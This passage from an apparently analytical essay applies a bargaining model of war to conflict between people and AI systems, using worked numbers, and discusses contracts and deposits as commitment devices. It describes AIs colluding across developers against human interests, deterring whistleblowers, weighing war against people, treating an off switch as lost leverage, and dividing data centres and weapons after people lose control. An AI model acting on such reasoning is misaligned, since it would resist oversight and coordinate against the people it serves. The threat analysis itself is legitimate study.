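A smart contract could help with part of this. A developer could lock the payment in the contract, so that the developer couldn't take it back, and name independent evaluators to release it. But the AI would have to believe that the contract existed, and the developer controls most of what the AI can see. If the payment went to a wallet, the company running the AI might also be able to copy the key. The foundation avoids the wallet problem because its trustees hold the money, though the AI then has to trust them.

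### Why commitment matters to both sides

Goldstein explains why a failure to commit could lead to violence even when both sides would prefer peace. In the bargaining model he borrows from research on war, two sides, A and B, dispute a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction *d* of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability *p*, A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) of the pot from war, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

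If each side has an even chance of winning and fighting destroys a fifth of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Both do better under any split that gives each more than 0.4, so A's share could be anything between 0.4 and 0.6. Peace can still fail if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 0.56, and together they want more than the whole pot. A commitment device doesn't resolve such a disagreement, which Goldstein thinks is likely between people and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the two have never fought.

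A contract could help when the balance of power is changing. Suppose an AI would have a 10 percent chance of winning a war against people now and a 90 percent chance later. The two sides divide a pot of 1 in each of two periods, and whoever wins an early war gets 0.8 in each period. People can expect 1.44 from fighting now. If they wait, they can get at most 1 in the first period, even if the AI gives up everything. In the second period, the AI can expect 0.72 from war and will accept no less, which leaves people at most 0.28. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.28, so people do better by attacking now.

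This leaves both sides worse off. If they split each pot 80 to 20 in people's favour, people would get 1.6 and the AI would get 0.4, compared with the 0.16 it would get from an early war. But the AI could gain 0.52 by breaking the agreement in the second period. People foresee this, so they can't rely on the AI's promise unless something binds the AI to it. The AI therefore has as much reason as people to want a way to commit itself.

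Some concessions make the problem worse because they shift power. An AI that accepts an off switch has less power in every later negotiation, and so do people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein's suggestions include slowing the growth of AI capabilities, giving AIs property and contract rights so that they gain from trade, and including them in democratic institutions. He also suggests building AIs with different architectures, because AIs that think differently may find it harder to act together. This would weaken coordination among near-copies but give the different AIs more use for contracts.

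The same reasoning applies to two AIs from different developers. If one expects a much more capable version of itself next year, the other has reason to doubt any agreement they make now, and may prefer to betray its partner to humans while it still can.

### What a contract could add between AIs of different makers

AIs acting against human interests could use a contract for the same things as honest agents, such as pooling money to hire computing power or paying each other for small, checkable jobs. They could also use one to recruit an agent they have never met, though investigators could read the contract too.

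A contract would do much less to stop a member from reporting the others because, as with a cartel, it couldn't detect a confidential report. It could instead take everyone's deposit if an oracle signaled that people had discovered the plan. But if each of ten members had a 5 percent chance of reporting the plan, a loyal member would have about a 37 percent chance of losing its deposit because of someone else's report. By the deposit formula, offsetting a reward of 10 USDC would then take a deposit of about 16 USDC. Authorities could see the size of the deposit on the ledger and raise the reward enough to make reporting worthwhile.

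A promise not to build a stronger successor has a similar weakness, because training happens on private computers. Even if outsiders could detect a breach, the deposit would have to be very large. In the example of a shifting balance of power, the stronger side gains 0.52 of a period's resources by breaking the agreement, but would receive only 0.4 over both periods by keeping it. It couldn't cover the deposit even if it pledged everything it expected to receive.

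Dividing power after people had lost control would be harder still. The AIs would want to divide data centres, factories and weapons, and a contract can't transfer any of these unless whoever physically controls them obeys it. A dollar stablecoin would be worth little if the company that redeems it no longer existed. The ledger runs on computers that need electricity and repairs, and an AI that controlled enough of them could block the payment it owed or rewrite the record of its promise.
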